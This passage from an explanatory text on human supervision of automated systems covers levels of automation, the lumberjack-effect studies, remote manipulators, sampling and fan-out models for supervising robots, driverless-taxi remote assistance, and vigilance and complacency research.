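| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to |
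| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

These paraphrases follow a rewording from 2000 that most later writers use. In the 1978 version, the computer at level 10 also decided whether to do the job.

If the operator is busy and doesn't respond, a level 5 computer waits, while a level 6 computer goes ahead. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the operator learns afterwards. Because the list combines whether the computer needs permission with what the operator is told, there is no reason to think the step from level 2 to level 3 is as large as the step from 5 to 6. The numbers therefore show the order of the levels, but adding or averaging them isn't meaningful.

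The list also covers only choosing and carrying out an action. At level 4, the computer recommends one action, but either the computer or the operator may have gathered the facts behind the recommendation.

### A level for each stage

In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and the psychologist Christopher Wickens applied levels of automation separately to four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The level can differ from stage to stage. For example, a hospital computer might diagnose a patient by itself but leave a doctor to choose the treatment.

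Take a car that guards against running into the vehicle ahead. Its radar measures the gap and how fast the gap is closing, and a computer divides one by the other:

time to collision = gap ÷ closing speed = 25 metres ÷ 10 metres per second = 2.5 seconds

Suppose the car sounds a chime at this point, the vehicle ahead holds its speed, and the driver starts braking 1.5 seconds later. The gap is then 10 metres. If the brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, the driver needs

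10² ÷ (2 × 8) = 6.25 metres

to match the other vehicle's speed, and does it with nearly 4 metres to spare. A driver who takes 2 seconds to react has only 5 metres left, and hits the other vehicle at about 4.5 metres per second. A more automated car brakes by itself once the time to collision falls to 1 second, whether or not the driver has reacted.

| Stage | Car that warns | Car that also brakes |
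|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | High: radar measures the gap continuously | High: the same |
| Analysing it | High: a computer works out the time to collision | High: the same |
| Choosing an action | Level 4: the chime in effect recommends braking | Level 7: the computer decides to brake and shows the driver that it has |
| Carrying it out | None: the driver brakes | High: the computer applies the brakes |

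The ten levels fit the third stage best, so the scores for the other stages are rougher. Even scoring the third row takes some judgement. The warning car belongs at level 1 if its chime only signals danger and the driver must choose between braking and swerving. The braking car looks more like level 6 if the driver has time to cancel the automatic braking.

Scoring by stage is still useful because it shows where a fault would do damage. If the radar misses a motorcycle, neither car warns or brakes, and both drivers have to notice the danger themselves. If the radar mistakes a bridge for a stationary lorry, the warning car annoys its driver, but the braking car may stop on a motorway.

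In outline, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens wanted designers to pick a level of automation for each stage and ask how it would affect the operator's workload, situation awareness and skill, and whether it would encourage complacency. Designers would then consider how reliable the automation is and how much harm its mistakes could do. A high level is easier to justify for gathering information than for choosing an action with serious consequences.

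### Other people's ladders

Other schemes define their levels differently because their makers wanted to track different things. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) wanted intermediate arrangements that would keep operators involved. They divided control into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out, and at each of ten levels they assigned these roles to the person, the computer or both. At the batch processing level, for instance, the person works out and selects the actions and the computer carries them out, much as in the nut program.

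SAE International, a society of vehicle engineers, defines six levels of driving automation, numbered 0 to 5. At level 1 the car continuously helps with steering or speed, and at level 2 with both. The driver must keep watching the road at both levels. At level 3 the car drives itself in certain conditions, but the driver must take over when alerted. A level 4 car can also get itself to safety if something goes wrong, but it drives itself only in permitted conditions, such as on certain streets in good weather. A level 5 car could do all this anywhere a person could drive. The braking car in the example scored high at every stage, but SAE would put it at level 0 because it intervenes only briefly and the driver does all the sustained driving.

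The NRC's guidelines for control rooms define five levels of automation: manual operation, shared operation, operation by consent, operation by exception and autonomous operation. Operation by consent and operation by exception are close to levels 5 and 6 of the older list.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), K. J. Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang proposed five levels, each defined by the role left to the user. The table adds an invented example, an agent that arranges a business trip.

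| User's role | How the work proceeds | Arranging a trip |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user directs, and the agent helps on request | The agent finds flights on the dates the user gives |
| Collaborator | Both plan and work, and either can take over a step | The user edits the itinerary while the agent compares hotels |
| Consultant | The agent leads, and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences | The agent asks whether a cheaper fare is worth a 5 a.m. start |
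| Approver | The agent works alone but needs consent for risky or pre-agreed steps | The agent asks before it pays |
| Observer | The agent works alone, and the user can watch and stop it | The agent books everything and keeps a log |

The consultant has no real counterpart in the 1978 list, where the computer offers options or takes action but never asks the person for information. Feng and his colleagues also treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every payment. But the user may be an observer while that agent searches for flights and an approver when it pays for them, so one label for the whole agent can hide the difference that matters most to the user.

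### Higher trees

The usual fear about choosing a higher level of automation is that it will improve performance while it works but leave people worse off when it fails than if they'd had less of it. Wickens and his colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two others tested it by combining the results of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation.

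They counted one system as more automated than another if it had a higher level of automation at the same stage or extended to a later stage. By that rule, the braking car is more automated than the warning car. The rule cannot rank a car with excellent radar and no automatic brakes against one with poor radar that brakes by itself, but none of the 18 experiments involved such a comparison.

Few of the original articles reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and her colleagues worked with rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked the systems by degree of automation and again by results, counting results as tied if the difference was not statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which is +1 if the two rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated.

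| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit in normal operation is well supported, with a probability below 0.001 of arising by chance if there were no real relationship. The other three results are much closer to the usual threshold of 0.05, with probabilities of 0.03 for performance after a breakdown, 0.056 for workload and 0.049 for situation awareness. All three come from one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. One-sided tests are defensible when researchers state the prediction beforehand, but an ordinary two-sided test would double these probabilities, putting all three above the threshold.

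Rankings also omit the size of an effect. If scores after a breakdown fall as automation increases, and the differences are significant, tau is −1 whether the scores fall from 90 to 89 to 88 or from 90 to 60 to 30.

A designer needs to know how much time automation saves in normal operation and how much it loses in a breakdown. If, hypothetically, a higher degree of automation saves 1 minute on every normal job and adds 200 minutes whenever it breaks down, it saves time overall as long as fewer than about 1 job in 200 has a breakdown. If a breakdown adds only 20 minutes, the automation can fail ten times as often and still save time.

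The most practical finding came from six of the experiments, which compared systems that only gathered or analysed information with systems that also helped to choose an action. Among these, tau rose to +0.68 for normal performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and her colleagues therefore advised designers who worry about recovery to keep people at least partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions. In their view, choosing actions helps people stay aware of the situation.

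The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of those six experiments measured how well people worked by hand after a breakdown, and both came from one research group in Berlin. Endsley and Kaber's experiment, one of the 18, also suggests a somewhat different boundary. Their participants recovered worse when the computer had been carrying out the actions, but had higher situation awareness when it had been selecting them.

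Automation that only helps people see can also cause problems. In a simulated air-traffic task, *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) combined a simple aid that highlighted possible conflicts between aircraft with a more automated one. Having both could help when only the more automated aid failed. If the highlighting also failed, participants were worse at noticing the failure, apparently because they had relied on it to know where to look.

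### Trained crews in a nuclear simulator

Only three of the 18 experiments used expert operators. Most of the others used students who had practised a laboratory task. Pak (2026), in *GenAI as Complete Cognitive Automation for Untrained Users at Population Scale*, writes that researchers established such effects exclusively in trained operators, which is true only if an hour or so of practice counts as training. But his main point still holds, that nobody yet knows whether the lumberjack effect applies to the nearly one billion people who now use generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) for tasks of every kind.

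The best-known challenge came from a study of highly skilled operators, Jamieson and Skraaning's *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator, either manually or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. Situation awareness was better with more automation, the opposite of the prediction. The degree of automation had no detectable effect on workload or on how well the crews dealt with failures.

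Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the experiment had not tested the model. In the simulator, a plant valve failed while the procedure system kept working. If a computer is correctly guiding the crew through a procedure when a valve sticks, more help from it might well make the fault easier to handle. In a proper test, the procedure system would become unavailable or recommend a wrong step.

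This objection is hard to answer, though the distinction is not always clear in real accidents. In the 737 MAX accidents, the software acted on a false sensor reading, and the pilots had to cope with the false reading and the software's response at the same time. The experiment is therefore relevant to one kind of emergency that designers care about, but that kind differs from the breakdowns in the 2014 analysis.

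Wickens and colleagues also doubted the measure of situation awareness. Operators had to identify which measurements in the plant were important, and an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Each arrangement of the experiment had only eight crews, perhaps too few to reveal a moderate loss of performance. Jamieson and Skraaning did not measure routine performance, so they could not have observed a trade-off between performance in routine operation and performance during failures, even if one existed.

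The crews' opinions fitted the lumberjack model better than their performance did. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a presentation by Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), gives figures for what appears to be the same experiment. Operators reported more difficulty with being out of the loop when the automation did more, and the statistical evidence for this (p below 0.01) was stronger than for the improvement in situation awareness (p = 0.05). Such ratings can be wrong, but these came from people who knew the work and were asked directly about the problem in dispute.

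Jamieson and Skraaning answered that their awareness measure had detected differences between scenarios, and that similar methods had revealed expected effects in other experiments at the same laboratory. Their reply, *The Harder They Fall* (2020), addressed the criticisms one by one and kept their sceptical conclusion.

The presentation describes two more tests of the same idea. In an earlier experiment, automated procedures improved performance in normal operation and had no effect on failures, workload or situation awareness. But the participants worked alone and were free to ignore the system, and judging by the statistics, there may have been only six of them. In 2009 the researchers studied automation that took a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power. They identified 17 episodes in which operators were probably out of the loop and 127 in which they weren't. After experts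 examined the 17, the researchers reported that the expected loss of performance was absent. But the study was exploratory and was designed to look for problems under high automation, not to compare high with low.

Together, the nuclear studies are a good reason not to assume that a skilled crew's performance will suffer as much as a student's when automation fails. They are weaker evidence that it won't suffer at all, and an earlier experiment with professionals suggests that it does. In 2001, Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder gave commercial pilots in a full-scope simulator different degrees of automation. With more automation, the pilots performed better while it worked and worse when it failed.

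### Can anyone measure a level?

Another study by Jamieson and Skraaning raises a more basic difficulty. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer had sorted six realistic scenarios by level of automation for a 1998 simulator experiment. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to check the sorting against the record of what the equipment had done. They counted how often the automatic controllers, protections and programs had acted, added up how long each was active, and in some versions subtracted the work operators had done by hand. None of the calculations reproduced the experts' classification, and Jamieson and Skraaning could give a scenario almost any level by choosing which counts to combine.

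A laboratory task avoids this because the experimenter builds it around one or two functions. A power station has hundreds, and what its automation does depends on the state of the plant.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the US Department of Defense, came to a similar view of military systems. In 2012 it urged the department to abandon its efforts to define levels of autonomy, which it thought had wasted time and money. It objected that the definitions treated autonomy as a component of the machine rather than a capability of the people and machines together. A drone may hold its height by itself, share route planning with its operator and leave the choice of targets entirely to a person, and any of these may change during a flight, so no single level of autonomy describes the whole system.

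### Designing for interdependence

*Coactive Design* (2014), by the roboticists Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and their colleagues, is the fullest attempt to replace levels of automation. They thought levels encouraged designers to see work as something to move from the person to the machine. They wanted designers to start from interdependence, the ways in which people and machines rely on each other while doing a job together. This reliance is necessary when neither can do the work alone, and optional when, for example, a person could help a capable robot work faster or more reliably.

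The designer breaks the job into steps and, for each step, asks how well the main performer could do it alone and what the others could contribute. A simplified version for the undersea arm might look like this.

| Step | The arm alone | What the operator could add |
|---|---|---|
| Find the nut | Cannot do it | Must show the arm where it is |
| Grip it | Usually succeeds but sometimes slips | Could see a slip on camera and correct it |
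| Turn it | Reliable | Little |
| Tell when it is free | Reliable unless the nut is rusty | Could recognise rust and change the force limit |

The designer then works out what each kind of help requires. To correct a slip, the operator needs a camera view of the gripper, a warning before the arm pulls, and a way to nudge the arm without cancelling the program. Johnson and his colleagues call these needs observability, predictability and directability, adding predictability to the pair that Christoffersen and Woods had proposed. A designer using ordinary allocation might assign gripping to the arm because it usually succeeds, and would then have no reason to provide the camera.

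Johnson and Bradshaw's institute, the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, used the method to prepare for a 2013 competition in which teams operated a simulated disaster-response robot over a poor communications link. Its team came first, which is encouraging. But the team was also very good at making robots walk, so we can't tell from one result how much the method helped.

Coactive design, too, still requires allocation. Filling in the column headed "the arm alone" means judging what a machine does well, as in the nuclear procedure of 1983, and someone still has to decide who normally performs each step. The table also grows quickly, because each new robot or person adds another set of possible combinations. However, coactive design gives designers a reason to build the connections between performers, which they can easily forget if they work only from a list of levels.

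### Description or design tool

Defenders of levels often reply that the lists were meant to describe systems, not to guide their design. That is a reasonable defence of the 1978 list, which gave researchers words for arrangements they had previously lumped together as "automatic". The defence is weaker for the four-stage scheme, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens offered as an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far.

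By the late 2010s Kaber, who had helped devise one of the scales for levels of automation, was questioning whether such frameworks were much use in design. Wickens (2017) defended them in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replying that researchers could meet some of these concerns by simplifying the trade-off model in some respects and elaborating it in others. Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with Kaber that the results of automation probably depend on more than how people process information, and that research should move from artificial tasks towards the problems of real designers.

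Levels seem most useful when they describe one function in one situation, because calling a whole plant "level 6" would tell its operator almost nothing. For example, a regulator can ask whether an automatic system will wait for the operator's consent before isolating a damaged steam generator (level 5) or go ahead unless the operator objects (level 6). The answer affects what the operator must be able to see and how quickly he must act.

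## Supervisory control and how much one person can supervise

A person who has ten seconds to veto a machine's action must be paying attention to that machine when the ten seconds begin. This is usually manageable with one machine, but a person responsible for twenty may be busy with another. Engineers originally turned to supervision to control a single machine that was too far away to steer, not to let one person oversee many machines.

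### Moving and waiting

In the mid-1940s Ray Goertz, at Argonne National Laboratory, developed mechanical arms for handling radioactive material inside a sealed room. The operator stood outside and moved a *master* arm, and a linkage made a *slave* arm inside copy the movement. Electric and hydraulic drives soon replaced the linkage. With closed-circuit television, the operator could then work from any distance, as Sheridan recounts in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*.

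By the early 1960s engineers were thinking about using such arms on the Moon. Radio takes about 1.3 seconds to get there and 1.3 seconds to come back, so an operator on Earth sees the result of a movement at least 2.6 seconds after making it. In the crossover model, that raises the operator's delay from 0.2 to 2.8 seconds, and the loop oscillates without settling at

ωc = (π/2)/2.8 ≈ 0.56 radians per second

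Without the radio delay the limit was 7.9, so the delay would force the operator to make corrections about fourteen times weaker. Feeding the slave arm's forces back to the operator's hand makes matters worse, because the operator feels each push too late and responds to a contact that may already be over.

Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, studied a simple task performed with a remote arm under a transmission delay. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, then tested both simple and complex tasks and found that most operators adopted the same strategy without being told. They moved the arm, waited to see where it ended up, and then moved it again. This "move-and-wait" strategy is stable because the operator never corrects an error that has already changed.

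It is also slow. Ignoring reaction times,

time with delay ≈ time without delay + number of waits × delay

If a job takes 30 seconds without a delay and the operator has to stop ten times, the round-trip signal delay to the Moon adds 26 seconds, nearly doubling the total. Ferrell could predict completion times accurately from measurements made without a delay. The important quantity was how much the operator could do between looks.

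One way to reduce the waiting is to have a computer draw the arm's predicted position over the delayed television picture. The operator sees the likely result of each movement immediately and can make several movements before stopping to check.

Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) went further and proposed putting a computer beside the arm to make limited decisions. The computer senses the contact forces and corrects the arm with no radio delay. The operator sends an instruction such as "turn the nut until it comes off" and may have to wait only once. Sheridan points out that this also helps over short distances, when an object is slipping from the gripper faster than a person can react.

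### Five functions and one bolt

Ferrell and Sheridan modelled supervisory control on the way a human supervisor directs a subordinate. Sheridan later gave the supervisor five functions: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. *Superman* (Brooks and Sheridan, 1979) describes the control system for his laboratory's undersea arm, which could remove a nut or screw in a bolt. Screwing in a bolt involves all five functions.

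*Planning* means deciding that the bolt should go in and how tight it should be, and anticipating what could go wrong. The program allows for three results: the bolt goes in properly, it goes in crooked and jams (cross-threading), or its threads never catch.

To *teach* the computer, the operator records positions and sets force limits at a console, as for the nut. The operator also declares the positions relative, so the computer shifts them to match wherever the hand is when the program starts. One program then works on a bolt at any angle. The arm turns the bolt once, and if the twisting force gets too high, the bolt is cross-threaded. Then the arm pulls back, and if it meets little resistance, the threads have not caught. Otherwise, the arm keeps turning the bolt until it reaches the chosen tightness.

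During *monitoring*, a pair of arrowheads on the screen moves down the list of commands as the computer executes them. If the arm hits something, it backs away, the console beeps rapidly and a warning flashes.

*Intervening* is simple if the operator only wants to stop the arm. Taking over with the master arm created a problem that autopilots do not have, because the slave arm had moved under computer control and the master had not. If the slave resumed copying the master, it would jump across the workspace. The computer therefore stored the difference between the two arms' positions at takeover and removed it gradually. The right speed depended on the emergency. Removing the difference quickly disturbed the operator's movements, while removing it slowly left him working with mismatched arms.

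*Learning* comes afterwards, when the operator changes a force limit or a step that did not work. SUPERMAN could make one such change itself, replacing the tool rack's recorded position with the one the arm had just found if the rack had shifted slightly.

Brooks and Sheridan's 1979 list ended with trust instead of learning. A supervisor who doesn't trust the computer to insert a bolt will watch every turn and have no more time for other work than someone steering the machine by hand.

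### The SUPERMAN experiments

In the report that introduced the ten levels of automation, Sheridan and Verplank had suggested that supervisory control would outperform manual control once a task was complex enough. Brooks tested whether it was worthwhile for realistic undersea jobs. His operators carried out six tasks while watching the arm on television, with one or two camera views.

Operators controlled the slave arm by hand in four ways. The best was a master arm that let them feel the forces on the slave arm. The others were a master arm without force feedback, a joystick that set the slave arm's speed, and switches that moved it one joint or one direction at a time. For supervisory control, they used the same devices to start a task, and the computer completed it.

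| Task | Supervisory control compared with manual control |
|---|---|
| Fetch a tool from a rack | Faster than all but the master arm with force feedback |
| Put the tool back | The same |
| Remove a nut | The same |
| Sort 13 blocks into two buckets | Slower than both master arms, faster than joystick and switches |
| Open or close a valve | Faster than every manual method with one view; with two, faster only than the harder methods |
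| Dig with a shovel | Slower than both master arms, faster than joystick and switches |

Supervisory control generally produced fewer errors such as collisions, dropped objects and improperly seated tools. But it also allowed a new kind of error, in which people sorting blocks occasionally pressed the wrong button and the arm carried the block to the wrong bucket.

The computer's advantage was greatest in fetching and returning tools. The rack was fixed to the vehicle, so the operator only had to press a button. For the nut, the operator first had to guide the hand to it, which took longer with the more awkward controls. People with only three hours of training gained more from the computer than those who had practised for about twenty.

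In principle, a computer could copy a skilled operator's best movement and perform it at least as fast. Brooks and Sheridan explain in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation* that SUPERMAN lost time calculating and followed fairly rigid paths, whereas people with a good master arm adapted their movements as they went.

The experiments covered 680 runs but very few people. Three operators did most of the tasks, and one did all the digging and valve work. The most experienced operator was Brooks, who had built the system and had over 200 hours of practice. For the nut and the valve, he calculated the supervisory times by adding the time people took to reach the object by hand to the computer's fixed time for the rest of the task, instead of timing complete runs.

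The comparison also leaves out the time needed to teach the computer. If writing a program takes 10 minutes and saves 20 seconds per nut, the operator recovers that time after 30 nuts. Writing the program is worthwhile on an oil platform with hundreds of similar nuts, but not for a single unfamiliar repair.

None of the runs included a signal delay, because that part of the equipment was not ready in time. Brooks and Sheridan argued that a delay would hurt manual control and make supervision look better. Ferrell's results support the claim about manual control. Whether supervision would look better also depends on how often the program gets stuck and needs help, because the operator's help would be subject to the same delay.

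Brooks and Sheridan also noticed that people complained of fatigue and boredom in the manual runs but not in the supervisory trials, so they gave rests between the manual runs and ran the supervisory trials back to back. They had not planned this comparison and did not test it. The supervisory operators were also starting a new task every minute or so, which is very different from watching a machine for hours.

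### How often to look

While SUPERMAN removed a nut, its operator only had to watch. Sheridan expected that many remote robots could be supervised from one command station. Whether they can be depends partly on how often each robot needs checking.

People can examine only one instrument closely at a time, because only the centre of the eye sees fine detail. Moray (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, therefore treats a supervisor as a single channel that takes in one source of information after another. He accepts that people process several signals at once in some laboratory experiments, but says they do not when they have to move their eyes across a large panel.

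In the 1960s the psychologist John Senders applied a theorem from communication engineering to such a panel. If a signal has a bandwidth of W, meaning it contains no oscillation faster than W cycles per second, evenly spaced samples taken 2W times a second are enough to reconstruct it. A gauge whose fastest oscillation takes ten seconds has a bandwidth of 0.1 cycles per second, so the operator needs to look at it every five seconds.

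Suppose an operator has three gauges, and each look takes half a second, including the eye movement.

| Gauge | Bandwidth W | Looks per second (2W) | Share of the operator's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.05 | 0.1 | 5% |
| Pressure | 0.2 | 0.4 | 20% |
| Flow | 0.4 | 0.8 | 40% |
| Total | | 1.3 | 65% |

Adding a second flow gauge would take 105 per cent of the operator's time, which is impossible. Three gauges would also be too many if they were harder to read. If each look took 0.8 seconds, the 1.3 looks needed every second would take 1.04 seconds.

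Senders and his colleagues tested the rule with four voltmeters whose needles moved at random, each with a different bandwidth. People pressed a button when a needle passed a limit. Beginners often looked at the meters in clockwise order. After several hours of practice, their glances followed the rule closely, although they were less and less aware of where they were looking. Senders also found that the rule matched pilots' eye movements better than the pilots' own descriptions did.

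Moray reports, however, that Hamilton did not find this pattern with a similar task. Hamilton suspected that people follow the rule only when working near their limit, and otherwise choose their own strategies. Moray and two colleagues found that people who could control the speed of the display looked at fixed intervals. The rule is probably most useful for estimating the minimum load on a busy, practised operator. Even then the estimate can be too high, because an operator who reads a needle's speed as well as its position needs, in theory, only half as many looks.

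A long look at one source also leaves the others unwatched. Moray and a colleague recorded every second where radar operators were looking. The operators seldom looked at a board of written information, but when they did, there was a 69 per cent chance that they would still be looking at it a second later. That implies an average look of about three seconds, nearly twice as long as a look at the fighter aircraft on the screen.

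The 2W rule also treats every signal as equally important and every look as free. In 1970 Sheridan asked how often a supervisor should sample a process when each look has a cost. After a look, the supervisor can predict the process for a while, but the prediction gets worse. Looking too often wastes effort, and looking too seldom means acting on old information. In a simple version of the problem, the expected loss per second grows steadily by k for every second since the last look. If a look costs c and the interval between looks is T,

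average cost per second = c/T + kT/2

This is smallest when T = √(2c/k). If each look loses 9 points and k is 0.5, the best interval is √(18/0.5) = 6 seconds, and the average loss is 3 points per second. Looking every 3 seconds or every 12 raises the average loss to 3.75. Because of the square root, the best interval is fairly insensitive to the loss per look, and quadrupling that loss only doubles the interval.

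A supervisor can't do this calculation for every dial. Moray notes that working out the interval and remembering when it ends would become a second task that competes with monitoring. People instead learn an approximate rhythm for checking the dials, which can be badly wrong after the process changes.

### Fan-out

Looking is only part of the work, because a supervisor also has to do something when a machine needs help. In 2003 the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a way of estimating how many robots one person could run, which they called fan-out. It uses two times:

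- *Neglect time* is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention.
- *Interaction time* is how long the person then takes to get it ready to work alone again.

In SUPERMAN, guiding the hand to the nut belongs to interaction time, and the computer's unscrewing belongs to neglect time.

While one robot works alone, the person can attend to others. The number that fit into that period is the neglect time divided by the interaction time, and the first robot makes one more:

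fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If each robot can be neglected for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of interaction, fan-out is 10/2 + 1 = 6. The person helps the first robot from minute 0 to minute 2, the second from 2 to 4, and so on. The person finishes helping the sixth at minute 12, when the first needs help again.

This schedule leaves no slack. In 2008 Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell argued that the calculation had to include waiting. A robot may wait because the person is helping another, because the person needs time to recall what it was doing, or because nobody has noticed that it needs help. They added this time to the interaction time. With 3 minutes of waiting,

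fan-out = 10/(2 + 3) + 1 = 3

Three minutes of waiting therefore halves the number of robots one person can supervise. In a simulation of uncrewed aircraft, Cummings and Mitchell found that accounting for such delays reduced the predicted number of aircraft per operator by up to 67 per cent. The largest cause was operators losing track of the situation. Even when the aircraft needed a person only for exceptions, the reduction was 36 per cent.

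Adding all waiting to the interaction time gives a conservative estimate of how many robots one person can supervise. Three minutes spent working out what a robot was doing use up the person's time, but while a robot waits in a queue, the person is usefully helping another. In the example, a person could run seven robots if each stood idle for 2 minutes in every 14. Fan-out is the number of robots a person can keep working without such pauses, so an owner with cheap robots and expensive staff might sensibly exceed it.

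If the neglect and interaction times vary randomly around averages of 10 and 2 minutes, a standard queueing model predicts that each of the six robots will wait nearly 3 minutes for help, and that on average only four will be working. The person will still be idle about a fifth of the time, because the requests come in bunches.

### Missiles, swarms and driverless cars

Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain measured a limit directly in an experiment published in 2007. They asked 42 US Navy personnel to supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles, which flew themselves but sometimes needed a new target. With 16, people did significantly worse on three measures of performance and had poorer situation awareness. Cummings and Guerlain pointed to similar results in air traffic control, where controllers did worse with 17 aircraft than with 10 or 11. They suggested that performance falls once a person is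 busy more than about 70 per cent of the time. In the robot example, 70 per cent of six is 4.2, so a cautious designer would assign four robots.

One person can supervise many more machines if they do not have to deal with each one individually. In a 2021 field exercise run by DARPA, the American military research agency, one person directed a swarm of more than 100 drones and ground robots. The commander assigned tactics to groups of them, much as an officer might send a platoon to surround a building. Researchers led by Julie Adams of Oregon State University estimated the commander's workload from body sensors. It often exceeded their threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time. The result is consistent with the missile experiment, because an instruction to thirty robots counts as a single interaction.

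When a driverless taxi meets something its software cannot handle, such as a blocked street, it sends a request to a remote assistant, who looks through its cameras and answers a question or suggests a path. The car still drives itself. In late 2023 the American company Cruise, which has since closed its taxi business, said that its cars were receiving such help 2 to 4 per cent of the time. At 3 per cent, one assistant could in theory cover 33 cars. Cruise had one for every 15 to 20, which would have kept each assistant busy 45 to 60 per cent of the time, below the 70 per cent threshold.

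Waymo, the largest American operator, gave a much higher ratio in a letter to Senator Edward Markey in February 2026. By its own figures, it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars each. If every car were on the road, each could receive at most 1.4 minutes of help an hour on average, though the real limit is higher because some cars are always charging or parked. The assistants answer requests rather than each watching 43 cars.

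That distinction matters because fan-out assumes a machine signals when it needs help. Some failures produce no signal, and a person can find those only by looking. Suppose the supervisor of the six robots looks at each one for 5 seconds every minute while it works alone. That adds 50 seconds to the 2 minutes of interaction, so each robot takes 170 seconds out of every 720, and the person can run four. The calculation ignores the failures people miss even when looking straight at them.

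Fan-out also assumes that machines need help independently. If all six robots stop together, the last one waits 10 minutes. Robots that run the same software in the same place are quite likely to stop together, and so are copies of one AI agent that use the same faulty tool.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dead light as a junction where every driver must stop, but they sometimes ask a human assistant to confirm. According to Waymo, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day. So many requests came at once that a backlog formed, and some cars stood in the road and added to the congestion. Waymo said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. If the cars send fewer requests, each assistant can cover more of them, but more decisions at dead lights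 will go unchecked.

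## Watching for failures and taking over

Waymo's assistants can usually wait for a car to send a request for help, but a back-up operator may not get one. The operator has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, and then do by hand a job that the machine normally does.

In the 1951 report that Fitts edited, Henneman and colleagues warned that people make poor monitors. Later researchers distinguished four reasons: attention fades during a long watch, people check a machine less when it is usually right, they know less about a process they are not controlling, and they lose skills they don't use. These need separate treatment because a remedy for one may not help with the others.

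### Attention during a long watch

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force asked Mackworth to study how well men kept watch on radar screens. He built a plain clock face with a pointer that moved one step every second. Occasionally it moved two steps at once, and the person watching had to report it. This happened 12 times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, and the watch lasted two hours.

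Detection accuracy fell by about 10 per cent after the first half-hour, then declined more slowly. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. The double step was no harder to see at the end of the watch than at the beginning, so the decline came from the watcher. Mackworth found that people did better if they had breaks or shorter watches, or if he told them how they were doing. Amphetamines also helped in the short term.

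The clock test is a fairly pure case of monitoring, because its subjects had nothing else to do. Signals came every two or three minutes on average, whereas a back-up operator may wait years for a serious failure, a wait that is hard to reproduce in a laboratory.

### Checking a machine that is usually right

Most people who monitor a machine also have other work, and they have to decide how much attention to give the machine. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) gave 24 adults three tasks on one computer screen. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred and pumped fuel between tanks to hold two of the tanks at a set level. Meanwhile, the computer monitored four gauges and corrected any that went out of range.

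Sixteen gauge faults occurred in every ten minutes. If the computer missed one, the person had ten seconds to notice it and press a key. For some people the computer's reliability was constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute period for half of them, and 9 of the 16 for the other half. For everyone else it alternated between 14 and 9. Under both arrangements, the average number left for the person to catch was the same:

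(2 + 7) ÷ 2 = 4.5 faults every ten minutes

In the first ten minutes, people's detection of the computer's misses did not differ significantly between constant and varying reliability. In every later period, people caught significantly more misses when reliability varied. Their detection rate passed 80 per cent after the fourth period, while the rate stayed low among people with constant reliability. For the last 20 minutes, the computer stopped catching faults altogether. People used to constant reliability then improved, but never caught up with the others.

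The researchers had expected this because the psychologist Ellen Langer had proposed that people who repeatedly meet something in the same form settle on an opinion of it and stop revising it. People in the experiment seem to have done this even when the computer was poor. Those whose computer missed seven of every sixteen faults were no more watchful than those whose computer missed two, which is hard to defend as a sensible way to save effort. They also did no better at tracking the target or managing the fuel, so the neglect had no benefit that the experimenters could measure.

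*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with 40 people, in which the difference emerged after about 20 minutes. When the gauges were their only task, people were very efficient at catching what the computer missed, whether or not its reliability varied. The problem therefore differed from the one Mackworth had studied, because these people could still watch gauges well but stopped doing so when they had other work and the computer seemed to be working well.

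Complacency means checking an automatic process less often than its actual reliability warrants. The experiments counted missed faults, not how often people checked, so complacency is only inferred from the results. People may also miss a fault because they look at a gauge without taking in what it shows.

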